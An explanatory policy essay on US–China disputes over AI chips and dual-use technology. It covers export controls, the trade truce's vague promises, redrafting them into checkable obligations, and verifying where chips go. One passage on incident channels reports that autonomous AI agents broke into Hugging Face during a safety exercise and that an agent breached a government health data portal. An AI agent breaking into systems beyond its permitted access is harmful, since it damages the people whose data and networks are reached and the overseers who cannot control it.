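# How Rival States Can Handle Disputes and Breaches over Dual-Use AI and Semiconductor Technology

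## What these procedures are for

When one state accuses a rival of breaking a rule, the two governments need a way to find out what happened and decide what follows. Some rivals have agreed in advance on whom to call, what evidence to show, where to meet, and what the injured side may do if the meetings fail. The United States and the Soviet Union did so for nuclear arms and for warships at sea, and trade agreements routinely include such procedures.

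The United States and China have only pieces of such a procedure for AI chips and models, chiefly a trade truce that runs into January 2027 and an agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents. Washington says that traders divert its chips to China through third countries, while Beijing says that Washington's newest chip rule goes against an understanding between the two presidents. A full procedure might keep either government from imposing penalties before anyone has established the facts, such as where a shipment of chips went, though it would not end the rivalry.

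### Dual-use technology and who makes it

Dual-use technology means goods, software or knowledge with both civilian and military uses. The American and Chinese legal definitions overlap but differ. The US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, defines a dual-use item in *"Dual Use" and Other Types of Items Subject to the EAR* as one with civil applications as well as applications in the military, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. China's regulation took effect in December 2024, and CSET translated it as *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2026). It also covers services and anything that contributes to "the enhancement of military potential", a phrase that could include much ordinary computing.

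An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models, such as Nvidia's H200. It does very large numbers of multiplications in parallel, and nothing in the hardware ties them to a purpose. The US rule of November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the activities that models trained on such chips could support. Yet it exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks what an online shop or social network shows next. So the legal line runs between uses of the same machine, and a use is hard to see from outside the building. (The rule writes "super intelligence" or "SI" where most people write "AI", because an executive order changed the official term.)

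Trained models are easier to move than chips because a model's weights are a file of numbers that a thief can copy while leaving the original in place. The Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule included an export control on model weights, but the US government never enforced the rule. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the November 2026 rule removed the weights control.

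Some stages of the AI chip supply chain have very few suppliers. Nvidia, an American firm, designs the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. TSMC's most advanced production lines need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and are sold only by ASML of the Netherlands. The fast memory stacked beside the processor comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

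China's strength is earlier in the supply chain, in raw materials. In 2025 it produced an estimated 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey figures in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Manufacturers use such materials in semiconductors, satellites and military equipment. Either government can therefore hurt the other's industry.

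### How export controls work

An export control is a national rule that bans or requires a licence for transfers of listed technology to certain buyers, places or uses. Governments apply these controls through licences, blacklists and claims of jurisdiction over goods made in other countries.

A licence is permission with conditions, and a licence to sell the H200 chip to China can carry many. Until January 2026, US officials presumed they would refuse any application to sell such a chip there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips below a set performance level. To qualify, an exporter must certify that its shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States, and that the sale breaks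 no ban on military users. An independent US laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The exporter must also provide a list of remote users in China and seven other places, because a data centre can rent out a chip's computing power without moving the chip. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that the exporter must confirm that no banned user will get access, including remotely or after the sale, and that the importer must screen its own customers. These duties continue abroad, where US officials can make an end-use check (a visit to confirm where an item is and how the buyer uses it) only if the host government lets them in.

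China's licences work similarly. Under the regulation that CSET translated, a single-item licence lets an exporter ship a specific item once, to one end user, within a year at most. The Commerce Ministry has 45 working days to decide, not counting time spent verifying the exporter or end user on site. The exporter must report the item's arrival, installation and use, and apply again if the end user or end use changes. An American factory that buys Chinese gallium could therefore face the same kind of questions, and conceivably the same kind of visit, that Washington wants for chips in Chinese data centres.

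A blacklist names buyers instead of goods. The main American one is the Entity List, to which US officials added 140 entities involved in making advanced chips in December 2024, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. China has an "unreliable entity list" and separate export controls on named American organisations. Both governments now exchange suspensions of these restrictions. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Beijing extended by two months its suspension of measures against 11 companies on its list and of export controls against 16 American entities. Washington kept suspended a rule that would extend the Entity List to affiliates of listed firms.

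The broadest legal claims cover foreign-made goods. Under the US "foreign-direct product" rules, an item made wholly abroad can fall under American law because its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. One version, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Direct Product Rules Analysis Table*, applies when the maker knows that its product will go into something made, bought or ordered by one of a marked group of blacklisted firms. Such rules let the US government restrict what a Taiwanese factory sells to a Chinese customer. China has since written a counterpart, and Covington's *China Promulgates New Dual-Use Export Control Regulations* (2024) describes its framework as "not dissimilar" to the American one.

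The November 2026 rule extends the jurisdiction the US claims over goods to their use. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it gives companies headquartered in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power from covered chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this amount equals roughly 750 H100 or H200 chips. The requirement can apply to chips installed years ago.

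China's mineral controls combine several of these tools. In December 2024, after the United States widened its chip curbs, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It put controls on seven rare earth elements in April 2025 and, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), greatly widened them that October. Under the truce, Beijing has suspended the October expansion until 10 January 2027 and the December 2024 ban until 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington research institute, noted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the ordinary licensing requirements and a separate ban on exports to US military users remain in force. So if Beijing stops a shipment of gallium in December 2026, it may be breaking the truce or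 refusing a licence that the truce never guaranteed.

### Four events behind one accusation

The gallium shipment is typical in that an accusation can come before anyone knows what kind of event occurred. An infraction is an act that breaches an obligation. An incident is a harmful or alarming event that may be unintended and may breach no obligation. A dispute is the resulting disagreement between governments over the facts, the meaning of a rule or the right response.

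A government breaches a shared promise when it violates something both governments accepted. Beijing alleges that the American rule of November 2026 does this. Its Commerce Ministry said the rule runs counter to understandings between the two leaders, and threatened countermeasures while asking for talks, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. In the rule's text, the United States calls it "a logical extension of existing controls". Such an allegation calls for both governments to interpret the promise together, since neither can settle alone what they agreed. That is hard here because the ministry's spokesperson, quoted in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), speaks of a departure from the "important consensus" of the two heads of state without identifying a clause.

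A breach of one state's own law is a different matter, even when the chips are the same. A trader who buys AI chips for Malaysia and sends them on to China without a licence commits diversion, which means moving a controlled item to a user, place or purpose other than the one declared. This breaks American law whether or not China has promised anything about it, and China's foreign ministry, in Xinhua's *U.S. Chip Export Restrictions "Typical Economic Coercion"* (2026), rejects the latest American controls as "long-arm jurisdiction". Washington can prosecute the trader, revoke licences and blacklist his customers without asking anyone. It can ask Beijing for help, but Beijing has no agreed duty to give it. Treating the trader's crime as China's bad faith would start a quarrel between governments over a firm's conduct.

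After an accident, governments need to share technical details quickly, before they argue about fault. During a safety exercise in 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA reported both cases in its account of the planned US–China channel. If the portal had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have seen an American system inside a government network and had no quick way to tell whether it was a runaway test or an attack. A call explaining the technical details would have been a useful first step. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, told VOA that before such a call can happen, each government must require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on a threshold for telling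 each other.

The last possibility is that one side has misread lawful conduct. For several years Chinese companies that could not buy the best AI chips rented time on them in Southeast Asian data centres. US officials had advised that supplying computing capacity fell outside the export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), but an American analyst could still mistake the rentals for a form of smuggling. A misreading like this calls for clarification and, if the rules have a gap, a new rule that applies from then on, rather than a penalty that would punish firms for following official advice.

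According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), however, the bureau now maintains that its rules have barred such rentals since October 2023. The rule nonetheless gives data centres already providing the service 90 days to obtain a licence. Whether the bureau is right affects a good deal of computing power. According to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that overseas rental would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7%.

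### A hypothetical case: 400 chips

Suppose State A has licensed 10,000 AI chips to a company in State B for use at one declared site. A's intelligence then suggests that 400 of them, or 4% of the shipment, have gone to a military laboratory. If the chips were H200s, those 400 would provide a little over half the computing power at which the American remote-access rule takes effect. That amount would be useful to a laboratory but far too little to train a leading model.

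All four explanations fit this report. B's government may have broken a promise to A to keep such chips out of military hands. It may have made no such promise, and the company has violated A's licence and law, perhaps without any official in B knowing. A contractor may have sent the wrong crates to the wrong address. Or the 10,000 chips may all be where they should be, and A's analysts may have mistaken some other hardware for them.

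No higher authority can decide for the two states which explanation is true. The International Court of Justice hears a case between states only if both consent, and neither the United States nor China accepts its general jurisdiction. A's courts can convict a smuggler, but B will not consider itself bound by the verdict. The two governments must therefore persuade each other or act on their separate beliefs.

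Persuasion is difficult because the evidence is secret. If A shows B a satellite image or an intercepted message, B learns how A watches it and can block that surveillance. If A shows nothing, B has only a rival's word to rely on.

Private companies hold the better evidence. The exporter in A knows which chips it shipped, and the company in B knows which racks they sit in and who rents time on them. Under the January 2026 rule, for example, US officials learn much of what they know about an H200 sale from the seller's certifications, though the Bureau of Industry and Security says it will check them by "any methods it deems appropriate". Companies in both states have commercial reasons to disclose little, and the one in B may have legal reasons as well.

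Each state may also suspect the other's motives for talking. A may fear that B wants a forum on chips so that it can bargain away A's controls or learn how much A can see. B may fear that answering A's questions would concede that A's law applies in B's territory, and that A would use the answers to add names to its blacklist. The record between Washington and Beijing gives both fears some support. When the two governments agreed in 2023 to exchange information on export controls, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that her side was "not compromising or negotiating in matters of national security" (McDonald 2023, *U.S., China agree to talk export controls*). A year earlier, Beijing had broken off dialogues on military affairs and climate in retaliation for the US House Speaker's visit to Taiwan.

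It can also be unclear who speaks for the other side. The Commerce Department issued the November 2026 rule days before a summit between the two presidents. The announcement from its Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes that as a sign of a split within the administration. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, told Bloomberg that Beijing recognises the "different practices" of US agencies and has "some patience". At another time, Beijing might have read the same rule as the president's decision to abandon the truce.

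To handle the 400 chips by procedure, A and B first write obligations clear enough that both would recognise a breach. They also need ways to establish where chips and models are, and a line for warning each other when an AI system causes harm across the border. They then consult privately, ideally in a standing commission that existed before the quarrel. They can review dangerous encounters between their armed forces as navies do. Where one side declares a subject closed to negotiation, as Raimondo did with national security in 2023, the two need a way to discuss it without bargaining over it. If talks fail, they can settle the dispute formally through fixed steps and remedies. Finally, they need rules for what A may suspend or withhold in response to a breach, and a way for B to tell that A will stop there.

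## Writing obligations that both sides can recognise as broken

Whether State B has broken an obligation over the 400 chips depends on what it promised. Rivals must therefore first decide what their procedure will cover. They could limit it to accidents that both fear, extend it to promises about trade and technology, or use it to restrict AI development.

### What the procedure should cover

A procedure that covers only accidents would require the fewest concessions from both governments. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the planned American–Chinese AI dialogue in roughly these terms in November 2026. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.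 Each would gain some protection against mistaking the other's runaway system for an attack, but would have to admit failures and reveal something about how its models went wrong. To define a breach, the two must agree on what "serious" means. Even then, a government could hide an incident, and the other would not know of the breach unless it learned of the incident some other way.

Promises about trade and technology have more to offer each side, because each government can withhold goods that the other's industry needs. To show that it is keeping such promises, a government has to disclose licence decisions, customers and end uses. Some breaches are obvious, such as a tariff set above the agreed rate, because tariff rates are public. A slow licence is more ambiguous, because a ministry that delays an application to export rare earths may be retaliating or may be short of staff.

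Limits on AI development would address the largest dangers and require the most disclosure. Under one scenario, "Plan A", the two countries would declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. A simple number could define a breach, such as a training run above an agreed amount of computation, but the other side could not detect it without close access to data centres. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat and a fellow at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that Beijing would accept. He argues that China may see such a deal as a covert way to contain it, and that it is building towards nuclear parity rather than negotiating limits while it is behind. Washington is also reluctant. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported that President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2026 that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

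Kimmel also polled experts on what the two governments could usefully discuss, and published the results in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026. He asked two groups to rate twelve topics for an AI safety dialogue from 1 to 5 on feasibility (the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress) and value (the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI). The first group was seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The second was six people who work in AI safety or in "Track II" dialogues (unofficial meetings between experts from different countries).

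Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable but differed on whether it could work. The former officials put only two topics above 50% for feasibility. One was nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The other was using new AI models to find and close holes in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic on nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, four topics led:

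- the risk that AI models help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

The poll had only thirteen respondents, drawn from Kimmel's contacts and their referrals, so it cannot support fine distinctions between topics. All were American officials, so their answers are better evidence of how past talks felt to the American side than of what Beijing would accept. Still, it is notable that people who had negotiated with China were the more pessimistic group. The leading topics mostly involve dangers from third parties, where neither government has to admit anything.

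Kimmel would leave export controls to the economic channels that already handle them. That seems sensible for starting an AI dialogue, but it means that the two governments' most frequent accusations fall under their trade truce, whose promises are loose.

### Geneva and London, 2025

By April 2025 the United States and China had raised tariffs on each other above 100%. They met in Geneva in May and agreed to lower most of them for 90 days. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025), Washington would remove the duties it had added on 8 and 9 April and suspend a 34% tariff while keeping 10%. China would lower its own tariffs. It also made a vaguer commitment, in the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), to "suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures taken against the United States"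 since 2 April.

China made the first accusation within days of the deal. On 13 May the US Commerce Department warned companies that using Ascend AI chips from the Chinese firm Huawei could violate American export controls. Its first announcement said this applied "anywhere in the world", but the department later dropped those words. China's Commerce Ministry said the guidance undermined the Geneva consensus. But the American tariff commitments did not cover guidance on chips, so Beijing had to rely on the spirit of the deal.

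Washington's counter-accusation had more support in the text of the agreement. China imposed export controls on seven rare earths in April, and manufacturers abroad soon reported shortages. On 30 May Trump wrote that China had "totally violated" its agreement with the United States, and his officials complained of slow licensing. The controls came after 2 April, in the middle of a tariff fight, which makes them look like countermeasures. But they applied to exports to every country, and Beijing presented them as ordinary controls on dual-use goods, so it could argue that they were not "taken against the United States". Even a neutral reader might be unsure whether the agreement covered them. The law firm White & Case (2025) told clients that China would lift "certain" non-tariff measures from early April. The joint statement also set no quantity of rare earths and no time limit for a licence.

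The United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China in late May, which gave Beijing another grievance. After the two presidents spoke by telephone, negotiators met in London in June. China agreed to approve licences for eligible rare-earth exports, and the United States agreed to lift recent restrictions. It lifted those on design software in early July but left the Huawei guidance in place. The two governments did not settle who had broken the Geneva deal, and they published no full text of the London agreement.

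The negotiators could have fixed the clause in August, when they extended the tariff pause for another 90 days. The White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025) repeated the promise about non-tariff countermeasures "as agreed in the Geneva Joint Statement", but still did not say whether it covered rare earths.

### The affiliates rule and Busan

The next quarrel began at the end of September 2025, when the Commerce Department extended its export blacklist to firms at least half owned by companies already on it. China answered on 9 October with much broader controls, including a licence requirement for some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths. This requirement resembled the American claims over foreign-made chips. Trump then threatened an additional 100% tariff.

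Each government accused the other of bad faith, but neither act clearly broke the published text. The American commitments still concerned tariffs. China had promised to undo countermeasures it had already taken, but not to refrain from new ones. Both governments seem to have expected a standstill, meaning that neither would add restrictions while talks continued, but they had never written one down.

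Trump and Xi settled this quarrel in Busan, South Korea, in late October, and both sides shelved their new measures. At first the only published American record was a White House fact sheet, and a formal agreement was supposed to follow, according to Thompson Hine's *U.S. and China reach deal to ease trade tensions* (2025). Parts of the fact sheet were precise. It identified the controls China would suspend as those "announced on October 9, 2025". The American tariff terms were also dated. V. Alexander's *U.S. & China Trade Talks* (2025) lists a cut in the fentanyl-related tariff from 20% to 10% on 10 November 2025, and a separate 10% tariff that would hold until 10 November 2026. China's promise to issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite named the minerals but gave no date or volume.

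In the settlement, each government gave up a measure it had introduced only weeks before and received a concession in return. This may have given both a reason to adopt new controls before future summits, so that they have something to trade away.

### Promises with and without numbers

The presidents made further promises in Beijing in May 2026, including one that is vague and one that can be measured. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), China "will address U.S. concerns" about shortages of rare earths and other critical minerals, including yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. It will also buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year through 2028, on top of the soybeans it had already promised to buy.

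By September US officials were unhappy with both. They said that rare-earth deliveries were falling short, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026), but the promise did not specify what level of deliveries was required. Bessent could be more exact about farm goods, saying that China was on course to buy its 25 million tons of soybeans but behind on the $17 billion. Customs data later supported him, showing purchases of farm goods other than soybeans heading for a seven-year low, according to a Reuters analysis in The Straits Times' *China, US discuss tariffs, farm trade ahead of Xi-Trump meeting* (2026).

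Even a precise amount is of limited use if the parties have not agreed what must happen first. On 5 November a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson said that China would expand its purchases "only on the condition" that both sides carried out a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of each other's goods, as quoted in Financial Express' *China, US discuss $30 billion in reciprocal tariff cuts*. The White House account of the May promise contains no such condition. It also gives no formula for how the 2026 target will be "prorated", so the two governments could disagree about how much China owed for the year.

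This kind of disagreement is more likely when each government publishes its own account. The research firm Trivium China (2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the May summit and noted, for example, that the White House listed China's purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft without mentioning any American guarantee of supply.

In September the two sides extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. Bessent said this would give them more time for economic talks, but the extension did not change the disputed promises.

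### The chip rule of November 2026

The latest accusation concerns the American rule on remote access to chips, which the Commerce Department announced on 16 November 2026 and put into force on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Overseas data centres need a licence to give Chinese companies more than about 750 H100 chips' worth of computing power. The formal limit is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it counts as about 16,000 units.

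The rule also adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which US officials consider likely routes for diversion. According to the National Law Review, companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in these countries if monthly reports are filed giving each shipment's product, quantity, destination and users. Data centres that share workloads count as one, so a customer cannot stay below the limit by splitting a job between linked buildings.

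Beijing says the rule departs from the leaders' "important consensus", which The Straits Times interprets as code for the trade truce. The published American accounts of Geneva, Busan and Beijing contain no general promise to stop adding export controls, and the shelving of the affiliates rule covered that rule alone. Beijing's case therefore rests again on the unwritten standstill, or on something the presidents said in private. Washington would answer that it is closing a loophole. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department now treats remote use as a form of diversion, comparable to shipping the chips to China. On that view the rule enforces an old restriction, though a Singaporean buyer who now needs a licence would have trouble telling it from a new one.

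Beijing threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way". The suspension of its mineral ban was due to end on 27 November, and, as The Straits Times observed, Beijing could have retaliated without announcing anything new by letting the suspension lapse. Instead, the Commerce Ministry extended it three days before the deadline.

That notice is precisely drafted. According to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), the ministry suspended the second clause of its 2024 notice from 28 November to 27 January and left the first clause, which bans sales to US military users, in force. An exporter can tell what is allowed and for how long. Both governments write this carefully when they regulate companies but much more loosely when they make promises to each other.

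More measures that the truce did not clearly cover followed the next week. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reported that this rate was in line with what China had already accepted, although Washington warned that it could double the rate if talks collapsed. The plan may comply with the truce if the two sides agreed on a total tariff rate, but it breaks the truce if they agreed on no new tariffs. Beijing called for a return to dialogue and reserved the right to respond.

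On 30 November China announced that it would require export licences for certain advanced robots, their joints and their software from 29 December, citing national security (UA.News, *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29*, 2026). This could be the threatened countermeasure under another name or a policy that was coming anyway, and American officials have no agreed way to find out which. It also weakens Beijing's complaint about the chip rule, because if the leaders' consensus forbids new technology controls, it presumably forbids China's too.

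The next day the ministry listed its grievances since Busan, including the chip rule, sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups and more than 20 measures by the US Federal Communications Commission, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*. By early December Beijing had not publicly presented any measure as its answer to the chip rule.

### A trade board that leaves out chips

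In May 2026, Trump and Xi created the US–China Board of Trade, a standing body for trade complaints that Beijing calls the trade council. Its remit is limited to "non-sensitive" goods, which the law firm Skadden (2026) explains excludes high-technology items and goods with military applications. American officials define non-sensitive products as those raising "few, if any, issues related to economic and national security". Disputes over AI chips, including the chip rule, therefore fall outside the board's remit almost by definition.

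The trade board's procedures would not help much anyway. Its two-page working procedures were published on 27 September. Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer lead for Washington and Vice Premier He Lifeng for Beijing, and their deputies meet at least once a quarter. In the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. and China created a new 'Trade Board'* (2026), the economist David Hebert objects that the document does not explain how the lead officials make decisions, whether both sides must agree, or who judges whether a promise has been kept. He concedes that a standing forum could settle problems before they escalate and that a flexible one can adapt faster than a treaty, but he thinks a farmer planting pistachio trees needs more assurance.

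The board's main project is the "30-for-30" plan, and China has made its farm purchases conditional on it. Each side has listed about $30 billion of the other's goods for tariff cuts, with 77 tariff lines on the American list and 1,619 on the Chinese one. Mondaq's *U.S.-China "30-for-30" Tariff Lists Are Out, But Rates And Timing Are Not* (2026) notes that the American entry for toys even excludes those with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Yet the governments have promised only to "consider" lower tariffs on these goods, and have set no rates or dates. The board first met by video on 13 November, with tariffs and farm trade on the agenda, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of trade council* (2026). An agricultural working group met in Beijing ten days later. The presidents met in Shenzhen between those meetings, but the first official accounts still gave no starting date for the cuts,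 NDTV reported.

### Redrafting a vague promise

The May 2026 promise on rare earths shows what a testable version would need. "China will address U.S. concerns" commits Beijing to almost nothing, because a polite conversation could count as addressing a concern. A version that both sides could check might read as follows, with figures chosen only for illustration:

1. **Item.** The promise covers yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, in the forms that an annex lists by customs code.
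2. **Threshold.** In each quarter, China decides at least 90% of the complete licence applications for US civilian buyers that fall due, within 60 working days of receiving them. It approves at least 80% of those it decides.
3. **Date.** The promise runs from 1 February 2027 to 31 January 2028. The two governments exchange their counts within 15 days of the end of each quarter.
4. **Exceptions.** Applications naming a military user do not count. China may refuse others on security grounds, but those refusals count against the 80%.
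5. **New rules.** Either government may adopt new export controls, but it must give the other 30 days' written notice. The threshold continues to apply to the listed minerals whatever new rules China makes.

Suppose 200 applications are due for decision in one quarter. China must decide at least 180 of them on time, and if it decides exactly 180, it must approve at least 144. If it approves only 120, both governments can see that it has missed the target, whatever its reasons.

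The threshold counts licences because Beijing controls them. A promise about tonnes delivered could fail without anyone being at fault if American factories placed too few orders. American importers know when they applied and when they received an answer, so Washington can keep its own count. The 60 days include site visits, which do not count towards China's own legal time limit. If the visits were excluded, a ministry could technically keep its promise while no yttrium was shipped.

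The clause on new rules matters most, since the published promises had no such clause and most of the quarrels since Geneva concerned new rules. Because Washington describes its chip rule as an extension of old controls, the clause should count a rule as new if a company now needs a licence for something that officials had previously let it do without one. The clause must also cover every part of the state, because the Federal Communications Commission is a separate regulator and Congress can legislate without the president's negotiators. The MATCH Act, now before Congress, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, which an analyst told CNA could be "a pretty big red line" for Beijing. Since no president can guarantee that Congress will not pass the bill, the clause could instead require him to give notice if it does.

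If such a clause had covered chips in November 2026, the Commerce Department would have owed 30 days' notice of its rule. It announced the rule three days before it took effect, so Beijing could have cited the clause and would not have needed to invoke a consensus. American officials could fairly object that buyers could use the 30 days to stockpile chips. The parties could address this by allowing immediate controls in urgent cases, followed by an explanation and early talks.

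Obligations are best written without terms that each side may judge differently. In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to steal trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to their companies. Kimmel calls the pledge unenforceable because neither side trusts the other to judge intent. He sees a similar problem in AI talks, where one government may take "secure and controllable" to mean safe for users and the other may take it to mean free of foreign influence.

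### The case for leaving promises vague

Negotiators often know this and write vague promises anyway, sometimes because a vague text is the only one both sides will accept. American and Soviet negotiators left terms in arms treaties open when they could not agree on them. If Washington had insisted at Geneva on a quota for rare-earth licences, China might have demanded the same for advanced chips, and the tariffs might have stayed above 100%.

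Vagueness can also make restraint easier. Because nobody can show that the November chip rule broke a specific clause, Xi can wait without appearing to tolerate an open breach. He said in Shenzhen that differences that cannot be resolved for now "should be managed in a constructive way". A clear, publicly announced violation would have put more pressure on him to retaliate. Another weakness of precise limits is that companies and governments can work right up to them. The American limit on remote computing seems to allow a Chinese company to rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected data centres.

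The record since Geneva partly supports this argument. The truce has survived several accusations that might have ended a stricter agreement. But it broke down badly enough to need rescuing in London within a month and again in Busan that autumn, and both times the presidents had to step in. Such rescues depend on two leaders who want to keep talking. Vague terms also work poorly for licences and shipments, because companies and customs officers need to know promptly what is permitted.

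Rivals could reasonably keep the leaders' statement general and attach a short annex of promises like the one on yttrium, limited to things that both can count. State A and State B could agree, for example, that their 10,000 chips will stay at the declared site unless A approves a move in writing. If the 400 missing chips had left without approval, that would then be a breach, and A would still have to prove that they had left but not what B intended.

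## Establishing what happened to chips and models

To convince State B that 400 of the 10,000 chips have left their declared site, State A needs evidence that B's officials can check for themselves, such as a serial number that appears on the shipping list but on none of the company's machines. A can look for such evidence by checking trade records, visiting the site or taking measurements from a distance. Each method exposes something B or its companies would rather keep private.

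### Trade records

Investigators can start with documents, which are the cheapest evidence to check. The manufacturer knows each chip's serial number and first buyer, and customs declarations and delivery notes should show its route. These records can establish that the chips reached B, or that a reseller sent some of them elsewhere, but not where a chip is today. Sharing them also reveals a company's customers, prices and volumes. Smugglers evade document checks by describing the goods falsely and using buyers that exist only on paper.

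In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of AI chips to mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*.

For licensed H200 sales, the exporter supplies both numbers that officials need to apply the cap on sales to China. One of them, Morgan Lewis notes, is the exporter's count of chips sold for use in the United States. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, considers the enforcement weak, as the full title of its *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* shows.

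Sellers can also screen buyers before shipping. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), an IAPS guide for policymakers, recommends searching corporate filings for hidden owners and comparing a buyer's declared use with its actual line of business. An order for 400 AI chips from a furniture wholesaler, for example, would be suspicious. However, ownership screening works only before the sale, so it cannot be used for ongoing monitoring.

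### What an end-use check can show

Establishing where chips are now requires an on-site visit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004), a review by the US Congress's audit office, describes how American officials carry out end-use checks after delivery. They visit the company and inspect the goods, or the records of what happened to them. They judge whether they can account for the whole shipment, whether the company is using it as the licence states, and whether its answers are evasive. Although these officials have police powers at home, they are not allowed to conduct investigations during these visits abroad.

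The auditors found that such visits were rare and fairly shallow. Between fiscal years 2000 and 2002, the Commerce Department approved 7,680 licences for "countries of concern", a group that included China, India and Russia, and completed checks on 428 (about 6%). Officials rated 82% of the checks favourable, meaning that they found the item at the location given in the licence and saw no sign of another use. Yet three-quarters of the officials who had done checks told the auditors they lacked technical training in key technologies such as electronics. Only 5 of the 25 companies the auditors visited had a copy of the licence conditions they were supposed to obey.

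The figures are old, and training may have improved, but an official on a visit can still see that a machine is in a room without knowing what it computed last month.

The department's way of recording results is worth copying. It used "unfavourable" for a discrepancy between actual and stated use, "inconclusive" for a check that officials could not complete and "limited" for one that covered only part of a shipment. In India, for example, agents could not inspect everything because a company had sent a computer to its office in another city. With only "pass" and "fail" to choose from, A's officials might have to report a locked door or a transferred computer as diversion.

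### American checks in China

End-use checks in China began after President Clinton's visit to Beijing in June 1998. The US Department of Commerce announced the hundredth check in October 2000 and presented it as a sign of cooperation. But access remained difficult, and the 2004 audit singled out China for limiting it.

In April 2004 the US and Chinese commerce ministries agreed on an "end-use visit understanding". It set procedures for visits and provided for consultations when problems arose, according to a US government fact sheet, *The U.S.-China JCCT* (2004). Washington said the deal would allow more high-technology exports, so China gained something from it too. According to USINFO's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004), Commerce Under Secretary Kenneth Juster was telling reporters by October that visits had become more routine after years of obstruction.

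The understanding is classified, so companies and outside researchers cannot tell exactly what China promised. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) describes some of how it worked. To make checks possible, American exporters had to obtain a statement about the end user from the Chinese commerce ministry for certain licensed items worth more than $50,000. The ministry therefore knew in advance which shipments the Americans might ask to see.

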